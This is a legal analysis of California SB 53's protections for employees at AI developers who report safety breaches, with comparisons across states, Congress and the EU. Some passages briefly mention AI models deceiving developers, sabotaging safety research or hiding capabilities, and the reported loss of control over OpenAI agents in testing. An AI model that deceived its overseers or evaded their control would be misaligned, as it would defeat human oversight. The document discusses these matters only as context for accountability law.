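Each side in American litigation normally pays its own lawyers, but Section 1107.1(f) allows a court to make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. A company that wins generally cannot recover its legal fees, although it can claim ordinary court costs from the employee. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1947* (2020) added the same rule to the general whistleblower law, and Smith thinks this made many sound claims worth a lawyer's time. Critics of the bill warned that it would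 encourage employees to sue instead of settling, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide by a firm that advises employers.

Lawyers for dismissed employees often work for a share of what the client recovers, so even a strong case is a poor investment if the client's loss is small. Fee-shifting makes the lawyer's pay depend on the work done, which helps employees who find another job quickly or mainly want an injunction. It matters less to a senior researcher who has lost millions of dollars in equity, since a share of that sum may be enough to attract a lawyer.

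But a lawyer cannot rely on being paid, because the court has discretion over the award and may reduce it. In *Cash v. County of Los Angeles*, a judge cut a winning plaintiff's fees by 30 per cent for reasons that included "unreasonable padding", according to *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), a case note by the law firm Proskauer. The California Supreme Court (2026) still listed *Cash* as pending in July, and the issues included whether such across-the-board cuts need closer scrutiny on appeal. A *Lampkin* verdict is also a risk, and it is hard to predict because the employer holds most of the evidence about what it would have done anyway. It is also unclear whether an employee who wins a temporary order and then settles has brought a "successful action".

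### Where damages would come from

Section 1107.1, in the text that FindLaw publishes, does not mention damages. Greenberg Traurig tells employers in a client alert, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, that covered employees may seek damages for any harm suffered. LawAI also expects a retaliation suit to bring damages, but neither identifies the provision that would allow them.

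For the general whistleblower law, the California Supreme Court in *Lawson* pointed to section 1105, which dates from 1937 and preserves an employee's right to damages for a violation of "this chapter", meaning Chapter 5 of its part of the Labor Code. The Legislature put SB 53's whistleblower provisions in a new Chapter 5.1, as the heading in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* confirms. On an ordinary reading, then, section 1105 does not apply to those provisions, and neither does section 1103, which makes a violation of Chapter 5 a misdemeanour.

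The gap may well be accidental. It would be odd to write detailed rules of proof for lawsuits over past dismissals, and to let employees who win recover attorney's fees, if they could never recover their lost pay. A court could infer a right to damages from those rules, or rely on California's general principle that a person harmed by an unlawful act may recover compensation. A company would argue that the Legislature listed all the remedies it wanted.

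The engineer can avoid this question. She reported a violation of state law, so section 1102.5 protects her too, and section 1105 gives her damages. She can also claim a civil penalty, payable to her, of up to $10,000 under section 1102.5(f). Someone who could sue only under section 1107.1 could not claim this penalty, because it applies only to violations of section 1102.5. LawAI calls the amount meagre, and $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

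A covered employee who reported a catastrophic danger that involved no breach of law has no claim under section 1102.5. Her best route to damages is the tort of wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which the California Supreme Court recognised in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980). She would argue that her dismissal violated the policy stated in section 1107.1. A jury could award lost earnings and damages for emotional distress, plus punitive damages if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The tort has no fee-shifting rule of its own, and it is less certain to cover punishments short of dismissal.

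Section 1107.1(j)(2) makes its remedies "cumulative" with those under other state laws. This clause counters the argument that SB 53's short list of remedies excludes the tort claim, though it does not itself create a right to damages. California courts are also less inclined than those of many states to treat a statutory remedy as exclusive, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). So a dismissed employee can probably recover damages for either kind of report, though this is least certain for reports of a danger that involves no breach of law.

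### The Labor Commissioner's procedure

An employee who cannot find a lawyer can complain to the Labor Commissioner within one year. She does not have to do this before suing, and she has three years to sue under section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 refers to administrative proceedings, which suggests that the Legislature expected the commissioner to handle these cases as well.

Section 98.7 of the Labor Code, as amended by Assembly Bill 1947, sets out the procedure for complaints to the Labor Commissioner. An investigator interviews the parties and witnesses and reviews documents, and the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If there is reasonable cause, the commissioner may ask a court for a temporary order. The commissioner should decide the complaint within a year. If the employee wins, the commissioner can order the company to reinstate her, pay her lost wages with interest and post notices to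 its staff. If the company has not complied after 30 days, the commissioner must sue it promptly, and an employee can ask a court to compel a commissioner who delays. If the commissioner rejects the complaint, the employee can still sue, and the time spent on the investigation does not count against her deadline to sue.

This route costs the employee little, but it puts a public official back in control of the case's pace. The commissioner may also close the investigation if the employee files her own suit over the same facts.

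### A case from dismissal to judgment

The following case, including its dates and amounts, is hypothetical. The engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds $600,000 of unvested company stock, which would become hers in equal monthly parts over the next two years. She reports the missing test to her manager and the attorney general on 9 March 2026, and the company dismisses her on 1 April. On 15 April she sues under sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 and for wrongful discharge, and petitions for a temporary order.

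In one version the judge refuses the order, and she finds a new job on 1 January 2027 at $240,000 a year, with stock worth $10,000 a month. In the other version the judge orders the company on 15 May 2026 to restore her job, salary and stock until trial. She wins in both versions, and the court enters judgment on 3 April 2028. By then her lawyers have worked 900 hours at $700 an hour.

| | Without a temporary order | With a temporary order |
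|---|---|---|
| Lost salary | $300,000 | $37,500 |
| Lost stock | $450,000 | $37,500 |
| Emotional distress | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Penalty under section 1102.5(f) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total for the engineer | $860,000 | $185,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $630,000 | $630,000 |

Without the temporary order, the company pays $1.49 million if the court awards the fees in full. That is more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a single breach of the transparency chapter. A 30 per cent cut in the fees, as in *Cash*, would reduce the total to about $1.3 million.

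The temporary order reduces the engineer's losses by more than three-quarters, which makes fee-shifting more important. A lawyer working for 40 per cent of her recovery would receive $74,000 with the order and $344,000 without it, for $630,000 worth of work. A full fee award would pay for that work, but only if she wins. If the jury finds that the company would have dismissed her anyway, she recovers nothing, her lawyers go unpaid, and she may owe the company's court costs. She would keep any salary she earned while working under the temporary order.

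Two years from complaint to judgment is optimistic. Lampkin sued in August 2017, and the jury reached its verdict in February 2023. PPG fired Lawson in 2017, and a federal appeals court did not send his case back for the trial judge to apply the right test until February 2022, according to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

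### Suits since January 2026

No known suit has been brought under section 1107.1 since it took effect. This is weak evidence of how often companies retaliate, because county courts keep their own files and many employment disputes go to private arbitration. The closest known case is Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX, filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. The complaint, Sanford Heisler's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), makes claims under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and for wrongful termination, among others, but not under section 1107.1. In November, four non-profits drew up a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

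## What a retaliation suit does about the safety breach itself

If the engineer wins everything she asks for in April 2028, the company will owe her lost pay, lost stock and lawyers' fees. But no court will have ordered it to run the biological-weapon test it skipped two years earlier. The remedies address her dismissal because that is the violation she proved.

### What the court decides and what it leaves open

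The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework, so the company's lawyer may concede that she had it and contest only the reason for her dismissal. The jury would then hear mostly about her job performance and little about the alleged safety breach. If the judge remarked that the company had skipped a required test, the attorney general probably could not rely on that remark in a later suit for the penalty, because courts generally treat an issue as settled for later cases only if the first court had to decide it.

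The wording on temporary orders helps her slightly more. A judge must grant "appropriate injunctive relief" on reasonable cause, and the California Legislature told courts to construe the whole act liberally, so the engineer could argue that the relief should include running the missing test. She would probably lose, because the order must be based on a violation of section 1107.1, while the duty to run the test is in a different code, with its own penalty and its own plaintiff. Reinstatement is more promising. If running the test was her job, an order restoring her old duties as well as her salary would bring back an employee who knows the test is missing and is legally protected if she reports it again, though her managers would still decide whether to run it.

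The suit can also bring out evidence. Before trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and her lawyers would ask for the test logs and the messages about the release date, which might prove the breach. But a company that concedes she had reasonable cause has a better argument for withholding the logs, and it will ask the judge to seal whatever it hands over as a trade secret. If her contract sends disputes to private arbitration, there may be no public file. Most employment suits settle, which ends the search for evidence. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general, so a settlement should not stop her from doing so, although a company could argue that a person it has already dismissed is no longer an "employee".

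### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX is the closest thing to a real example, though the facts come only from his side. According to the complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), he joined xAI in April 2024 and warned colleagues in January and July 2025 that the company's chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He proposed stronger biological-risk evaluations and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly called AI safety "useless".

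Kim moved to the safety team full time in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler on X. In August he sent the legal department a report on racial discrimination in the model, and on 12 September he briefed Elon Musk. Ba dismissed Kim three days later, shortly before he was due to present the work to the company's leaders, and told him that the safety project was "not working out".

Ba dismissed Kim two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so Kim had no claim under section 1107.1. He had to sue under the general whistleblower law and name laws he believed xAI was breaking. The complaint cites a federal statute on distributing information about weapons, California's policy against discrimination by AI systems, and consumer-protection law. If Ba had dismissed him a year later, Kim could have relied on the biological danger itself. He would still have had to prove that his warnings about it contributed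 to his dismissal, and xAI could have pointed out that the project Ba ended was about racial and political bias, which is not a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 would not have changed what Kim is asking for. He seeks damages (including punitive damages), his lawyers' fees, and a declaration that the practices described in the complaint are unlawful. He does not ask for his job back or for the biological-risk evaluations he had proposed. Read literally, the declaration might cover how xAI tested Grok, but all his claims concern his dismissal. Even his claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which can support orders against a business practice, is based on the firing.

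xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, and no news outlet appears to have reported an answer in court or a ruling since. The complaint says that most of the safety team left after Kim's dismissal and that Grok later produced sexual images of people without their consent, including minors. The official response in California came from the attorney general, who opened an investigation in January, months before Kim sued, as a later press release, the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), recalls.

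### Four cases compared with a citizen suit

The table compares the engineer's actual right to sue with a hypothetical one, under which SB 53 would also let any Californian sue a developer for breaking the transparency chapter.

| What happens | The engineer's retaliation suit | A resident's citizen suit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports the skipped test | None | Possible only if evidence gets out |
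| She reports it, and the company ignores her but does not punish her | None | Possible, and she could bring it herself |
| The company dismisses her and then runs the test | Compensation for the dismissal | Little left for a court to order |
| The company dismisses her, but the test had in fact taken place | Compensation, if her mistake was reasonable | Fails, because there was no breach |

When nobody reports a breach, a citizen has only the developer's own publications to go on. The Midas Project relied on these when it accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating California's new AI safety law. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to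 have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relies on proxy tests.

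The Midas Project had no right to sue, so it could not ask a judge what the framework means. It could publish its case and wait for the attorney general, whose office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. If an OpenAI employee had lost her job for making the same criticism internally, her suit probably would not have settled the framework's meaning either. The vaguer a framework is, the more easily an employee can show that her reading was reasonable, and the less reason the court has to decide whether her reading or the company's is correct.

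A citizen suit would add the most in the second case, in which the company ignores the report. SB 53 lets the engineer sue if the company punishes her, but she cannot sue if it thanks her and changes nothing. She can still go to the attorney general or refuse to take part. If she declines to approve a transparency report that lists the test as complete, section 1102.5 protects the refusal, so the company must either find someone else to approve the report or risk a lawsuit by punishing her. Refusing would still put her job at risk, and if she were punished, she could sue over the punishment but not over the test.

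In the third case the report has worked, and the suit is about something that no longer affects the model. The suit may still matter to her colleagues, who can see whether reporting ruined her. But running the test does not help the company in the suit, because her losses are the same either way. A citizen plaintiff, by contrast, wants compliance and has less to sue over once the company complies. In the fourth case the engineer can win even though the developer kept every promise in its framework. That rule is sensible, since an employee often cannot check what happened at an outside laboratory, but it means a run of successful retaliation suits would not show that developers were breaking the transparency chapter.

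Even if the law allowed citizen suits, a developer ordered to run a test its framework requires could amend the framework to drop the test and publish a justification. The false statement in its transparency report would still be a violation, but the court could no longer enforce the test.

### What becomes of a report

An employee's report can lead to public enforcement, and much of the argument for the retaliation suit depends on how often it does. LawAI explains that the Labor Code directs the attorney general to refer employees' calls to the whistleblower hotline to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. For a breach of the transparency chapter, that authority is presumably the attorney general's own office, since only he can sue for the penalty.

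SB 53 does not require the attorney general to go further. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from members of the public. The law has no similar provision for employees' reports to the attorney general, and courts do not normally order a prosecutor to bring a case.

The attorney general has even less to act on when a report describes a danger that involves no legal violation. LawAI sees no clear mandate for him to intervene in such cases, and no clear power for the Office of Emergency Services to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general may forward the report to the federal government, but LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks.

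The public would find it hard to tell whether the Attorney General had acted. The engineer's report is exempt from the Public Records Act, so journalists and advocacy groups cannot use that act to obtain it. The Attorney General sends the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of employee reports, but he need not say what came of them, and he must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality. With so few companies covered, even a count of reports by subject might identify someone, so the published figures may contain very little detail.

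Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows what public enforcement can seek. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July 2026, and Bonta sued on 16 November, after a formal investigation and a subpoena. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that his claims are public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a community's health or safety) and violation of the Unfair Competition Law. He does not claim SB 53's own penalty.

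That choice makes sense, because SB 53 gives even the attorney general only a penalty and does not mention orders to comply. A nuisance claim also does not require a breach of the transparency chapter, so if the court accepts the theory, the attorney general will be better able to act on a report that alleges danger but no violation than LawAI expected. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

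No report of the suit suggests that an employee's disclosure prompted it. The break-in was public, and the company had published a technical report about it. An insider could help more with what remains hidden. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. An employee who knew which logs existed could tell investigators what to demand. When the California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena, it invited anyone with information about such incidents to come forward.

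A report can also change what happens inside the company. Disclosures made through a large developer's anonymous channel go to its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. Directors who learn of the skipped test can order the company to run it, but SB 53 does not require them to, and the model could be on sale for almost three months before they find out.

The engineer's report may have a stronger effect on what the company can safely publish. Once the people who prepare the transparency report have read the engineer's warning, they can hardly claim the act's good-faith exemption for a report that lists the test as complete. The company may then run the test to avoid the legal risk, if it thinks the attorney general might find out.

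### Suing over the whistleblower chapter's own duties

Section 1107.1 also bans gagging contracts and sets out the duties to notify covered employees of their rights and to provide the anonymous channel. A covered employee who has not been punished might sue over a breach of any of these.

The section's wording gives an employee a good argument that she can sue over more than punishment. The court may award fees for a successful action over "a violation of this section", and the section includes the contract ban, the notice and the channel. California courts look for a clear sign that the Legislature meant to let private people sue over a Labor Code duty, and the section provides one by referring to a plaintiff and a civil action. A company would answer that the section allows only suits over punishment, because its burden-of-proof clause presupposes a prohibited action against an employee.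 No court appears to have decided the question.

For a safety breach, the most useful of these duties is the monthly update, which must include the action the company has taken in response to an anonymous disclosure. If the engineer used the channel to report the skipped test and heard nothing for three months, she could ask a judge to order the update. The company would then have to state what it had done about the test, if anything. This is as close as the whistleblower chapter comes to a court order about safety. She would probably have to give up her anonymity to get it, unless the judge let her sue under a pseudonym. The act requires only a "reasonable" process, and LawAI complains that it does not explain what that means. For example, it does not say whether the company's own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, may run the channel.

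### Penalties under the Private Attorneys General Act

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets an employee sue her employer for civil penalties that the state's labour agency could otherwise collect. The state keeps most of the money, so PAGA resembles a citizen suit for employees. It covers only violations of the Labor Code, however, so an employee cannot use it to penalise the skipped test, which breaches the transparency chapter.

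The engineer may be able to use PAGA to enforce the whistleblower chapter, which is in the Labor Code. Where the code sets no penalty, PAGA supplies a default, generally $100 per affected employee per pay period. Suppose a developer made 200 covered employees sign a contract that forbade reports to the attorney general, and kept it in force for a year of 26 pay periods. The penalty would be $520,000. Under 2024 amendments, 65 per cent of that, or $338,000, would go to the state and the rest to the employees. The amendments also sharply reduce penalties for employers that took reasonable steps to comply, and let courts order violators to obey the law. To sue, the engineer would have to be bound by the contract herself and would first have to notify the agency and the company.

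PAGA excludes most breaches of posting and notice rules, so it probably doesn't cover a failure to tell employees about their rights. The reporting channel requirement and the ban on contracts that restrict reporting are better candidates for a PAGA claim. Nobody appears to have tried either under SB 53, and a successful claim would remove obstacles to reporting but would not decide whether a model is safe.

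### The Unfair Competition Law

A private suit under the Unfair Competition Law could, in principle, end in an order to run the test. That law forbids any unlawful business practice and relies on other statutes to define what is unlawful. SB 53 may not prevent such a suit, because section 22757.15 reserves to the attorney general only the action to recover "a civil penalty described in this section". The section does not mention injunctions, and the California Legislature added elsewhere that the act does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law."

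The Legislature has been much more explicit when it wanted to close this route. California's consumer privacy statute provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law, and SB 53 has no such provision.

The California Supreme Court's decision in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) supports the same reading. Customers sued the bank over how it disclosed fee changes, relying on the federal Truth in Savings Act. Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under that act, and the bank argued that they could not revive the claim under state law. The court disagreed, reasoning that a suit under the state's Unfair Competition Law uses the borrowed statute to define what is unlawful rather than enforcing it, and offers its own, narrower remedies. Private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction and the return of money, but not damages. The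 court also relied on a clause in the federal act that preserved consistent state laws, and the savings clause in SB 53 could play a similar role.

A developer could argue that *Rose* concerned a federal statute, whereas the Legislature that wrote the Unfair Competition Law also wrote SB 53 and chose a single public enforcer for it. This argument is weak, because the court has let private plaintiffs borrow California statutes that gave them no right to sue. A developer could also point out that California courts have refused to let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to evade an actual bar on private suits. This argument is stronger, but a clause about who collects a penalty is a weak basis for such a bar. A suit that borrows SB 53 would probably survive these objections, though no court appears to have ruled on one.

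The harder obstacle is that a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The attorney general need not show such a loss, so his case against OpenAI will not settle who else can sue. A customer who paid for a model because its transparency report listed a biological-weapon test might qualify. Hugging Face has a more direct loss if it spent money responding to the break-in. A non-profit can also qualify. In a 2023 case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation loses money when it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. The four non-profits that drew up a complaint against five AI companies in November would need a loss of this sort.

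The dismissed engineer has lost her salary, but a court would probably trace that loss to the dismissal alone, because the company could have skipped the test and kept her on. This makes it difficult for her to get a court to order the test as well as her reinstatement, though she could argue that the skipped test led to her report and the report to her dismissal.

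## How Illinois, Connecticut, Congress and the EU draw the employee's right

If the engineer did the same job in Chicago, Hartford, New York or Paris, different laws would govern her dismissal, and most would treat her better than SB 53 does in at least one respect. Illinois and Connecticut borrowed much of SB 53's wording in 2026, but neither copied the provisions that let a Californian employee petition for a temporary order and recover her lawyers' fees. In both states she would have to sue under older whistleblower statutes that cover every industry, so her protection depends mostly on how strong those statutes are.

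### Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Section 20 of Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's rule almost word for word. Its list of recipients for employee disclosures is slightly better because it includes the state emergency agency that collects companies' incident reports. California's section 1107.1 does not cover employees who write to the equivalent office.

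But section 20 has no remedy of its own. It does not mention a burden of proof, a temporary order or fees, and section 25 provides that nothing in the act shall "establish a private right of action associated with violations of this Act." Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and retaliation is not among the conduct that can be penalized. A developer that punished a covered employee would break section 20 without owing anything under the act itself.

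Her right to sue comes from the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which the legislature strengthened with effect from January 2025. SB 315 preserves that act and adds a paragraph to it, section 15(e), which bans retaliation against anyone on a company's staff who reports a breach of the AI law in good faith or threatens to report one. The paragraph is not limited to covered employees, so it would protect the colleague who manages the launch calendar. It also does not specify who must receive the report. The neighbouring paragraphs protect reports to public bodies, supervisors, officers and board members, and a court might read a similar limit into this one. As written, though, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper about a breach, which neither of California's two sections does.

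Employees can probably sue over breaches of section 15(e), though a company could object that the section is part of SB 315, which creates no private right of action. The right to sue comes from section 30 of the Whistleblower Act, which predates SB 315 and covers breaches of the Whistleblower Act, not of the AI law. The legislature would also have had little reason to amend the Whistleblower Act if employees could not use the amendment.

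*Public Act 103-0867*, which strengthened the Illinois Whistleblower Act, lets an employee obtain a preliminary or permanent injunction, reinstatement with her old seniority, back pay with interest, front pay (future earnings, if she does not return), up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, and her lawyers' fees. The court must also award her a civil penalty of $10,000. California's penalty can also be as high as $10,000, but the judge can set it lower. The Illinois act does not include California's easier test for a temporary order, so a judge would probably apply the ordinary, stricter one.

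Illinois is more generous to the employee when an employer had mixed motives. Under section 32 an employer has a defence if it acted "solely upon grounds other than" the employee's use of her rights. D'Andre Lampkin lost in California on a finding that his employer would have acted the same way without his report. On the Illinois wording, that finding would not protect an employer, because a decision to which the report contributed does not rest solely on other grounds. But the act does not require the employer to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence, and it does not specify how closely the employee must connect the punishment to her report.

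The largest difference concerns dangerous practices that break no law. The Whistleblower Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" and who tells a government agency or a superior. The Act sets no threshold of 50 casualties and has no list of qualifying incidents. The engineer who is confident that a flaw would kill 40 people, the hardest case under section 1107.1, would have a claim in Illinois. So would a product manager with no safety duties who saw the same flaw.

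This protection matters most in 2027. Large developers do not have to adopt a framework or hire the independent auditor the act requires until 1 January 2028. Before then, skipping a biological-weapon test would not by itself breach Illinois law, although a false statement about catastrophic risk would. To be protected in 2027, the engineer would therefore have to report the false statement or the danger.

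Contractors also have a claim unless the company can show that they work free of its control, that their trade is independently established, and that the work is either outside its usual business or done away from its premises. In California, working away from the premises does not satisfy the third condition. A red-teamer who works from home is therefore easier to exclude in Illinois, though the company would still have to prove the other two conditions.

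The Illinois attorney general can also bring the retaliation case. He can investigate, issue subpoenas and seek the same remedies as the employee, which would help someone who cannot find a lawyer. In an earlier case, a police dispatcher was threatened and suspended after reporting misconduct to her supervisor. A comment in the National Law Review argues that, with the act's new protection for internal reports, her claim would now probably survive a motion to dismiss.

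Some parts of SB 315 may have no enforcer. The act requires an anonymous reporting channel, a monthly update to the employee who used it and a notice of employees' rights, and it bans contracts that gag employees. An employee in California has a good argument that she can sue over these duties, but the Illinois act does not let employees sue. Its penalty clause does not list these duties either, though a missing written notice might count as a document the company failed to transmit. The act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts from freedom-of-information requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but section 30 has nothing to do with employees. The reports are made under section 20, so a journalist could argue that the exemption does not apply to them.

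Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and publishes a list of those that have done so, so an employee there can be more certain whether the act covers her company. The Whistleblower Act applies to employers with at least one employee in the state, but the best-known developers have their headquarters on the West Coast. A safety researcher in San Francisco probably cannot choose Illinois law just because her employer has a sales office in Chicago.

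### Connecticut

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's law on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Section 2, which covers frontier developers, took effect on 1 October. It protects employees but does not require a framework, a transparency report or an incident report, so skipping a test does not breach it. Employees elsewhere can report breaches of duties like these.

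The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses California's definition of a covered employee and its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It omits one of California's three kinds of incident, that of a model evading the control of its developer or user. An employee who feared that a model might evade control would have to show that it could then commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, or help someone make a weapon.

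Section 2 also prohibits a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a "rule, regulation, policy or ..." that allows it to punish an employee for whistleblowing. Read literally, this forbids rules that permit retaliation but not retaliation itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the section this way, while *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*, by the law firm Hunton, describes it as a ban on retaliation. The wording favours the narrower description, but few companies write down a policy of punishing whistleblowers, so the section would almost never apply if read literally. A judge could avoid that result by treating a whistleblower's dismissal as the enforcement of an unwritten policy.

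Connecticut's drafters seem to have rearranged California's sentence in a way that changed its meaning. SB 53 lets an employee report to a superior or to a covered colleague with authority to correct the problem. Connecticut's version instead bars the company from authorising those people to retaliate, so Section 2 does not specify to whom a covered employee must report a catastrophic danger.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1,000 per violation and for an injunction, which an appeal does not suspend. That penalty is a thousandth of California's maximum for a safety breach, so only the injunction could influence a large developer. The act does not mention a suit by the employee, whereas its sections on AI subscriptions and AI companions expressly rule out private suits. An employee could argue that the legislature deliberately left her suit open, and section 2 preserves other remedies.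 But Connecticut courts presume that a statute gives no private right of action unless it provides one, and the legislature gave enforcement of this section to the attorney general.

She would have to bring her own suit under section 31-51m of the state's general statutes, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to a public body. It does not protect reports of dangers that break no law, or reports made only to a manager. According to Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023), she has as little as 90 days to sue and can recover only her job, back wages and benefits. The court may award fees to "the prevailing party", which could be the company. On the figures used earlier for the engineer's case, she would recover her $300,000 in lost salary but nothing for distress, and she would have to argue that her $450,000 in lost stock was a benefit.

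That suit also requires a suspected breach of law, and Connecticut has no rule about testing. She might cite a breach of California's act, since section 31-51m refers to "any state or federal law", but no court appears to have decided whether that includes another state's law.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act does not protect employee whistleblowers. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also reports that the final act omits these protections.

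New York's strong general whistleblower statute reduces the loss. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who disclose, to a supervisor or a public body, something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This will cover breaches of the RAISE Act once it applies in January 2027. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, she reasonably fears that evidence will be destroyed or that someone will be seriously harmed. She can sue within two years for reinstatement, lost pay and lawyers' fees, with punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously.

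An engineer in New York, which has no AI whistleblower law, is better protected than one in Connecticut, which does. Unlike the Connecticut engineer, she can report a danger that threatens only ten people, and she keeps her claim if she is a contractor. But she does not get an anonymous reporting channel or a notice of her rights, and her employer faces no special ban on contracts that silence workers.

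### The federal bill

A bill in Congress would let employees nationwide sue without relying on state law. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1792, and its House counterpart is H.R. 3460. It has not become law, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no computing threshold or revenue test, and its definition of AI covers most machine-learning systems other than common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. Both an OpenAI employee and an employee of a hospital software company could use it.

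She may report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." An AI security vulnerability is a failure or lapse in security that could allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Covering it would close the gap that SB 53 leaves for an engineer who fears the theft of a model's weights. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A company's breach of SB 53 is not a federal violation, so an employee who reported the skipped test would have to present it as a failure to respond to a danger. She probably could, since a company that does not check whether its model helps people make biological weapons is not responding to that danger.

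The permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and the employee's superiors. Journalists are not on the list.

She would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under a procedure and burdens of proof that Congress wrote for airline employees. That procedure gives her 90 days to file. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal district court and have a jury trial. The bill allows her to go to court up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after she knew or should have known the relevant facts, but these longer periods are of little use if she missed the 90-day deadline.

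An employee who wins would be entitled to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her lawyers' fees. In the engineer's case, the $300,000 in lost salary would double to $600,000. If the court counted her stock as pay, the $750,000 total would double to $1.5 million, more than the largest penalty California can impose for the skipped test.

The bill also bars an employee from waiving her rights under it by contract, including by agreeing to go to arbitration first. State legislatures cannot easily match this, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. An AI company in California can therefore often keep a retaliation claim out of open court by putting an arbitration clause in the employment contract, and only Congress can reliably stop that. The bill's ban on these waivers may do more than the doubled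 pay to get evidence about AI safety into a public record.

The bill creates no safety duties and gives the public no right to sue. The U.S. attorney general would receive reports but would not have to act on them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that supply AI in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 87 has applied the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive covers many fields of EU law, and each member state has to write it into its own law, so procedure varies by country.

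The EU directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work. That includes employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff and suppliers' workers. It would cover contract red-teamers, as well as the outside evaluators whom SB 53 leaves unprotected. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach within the directive's scope.

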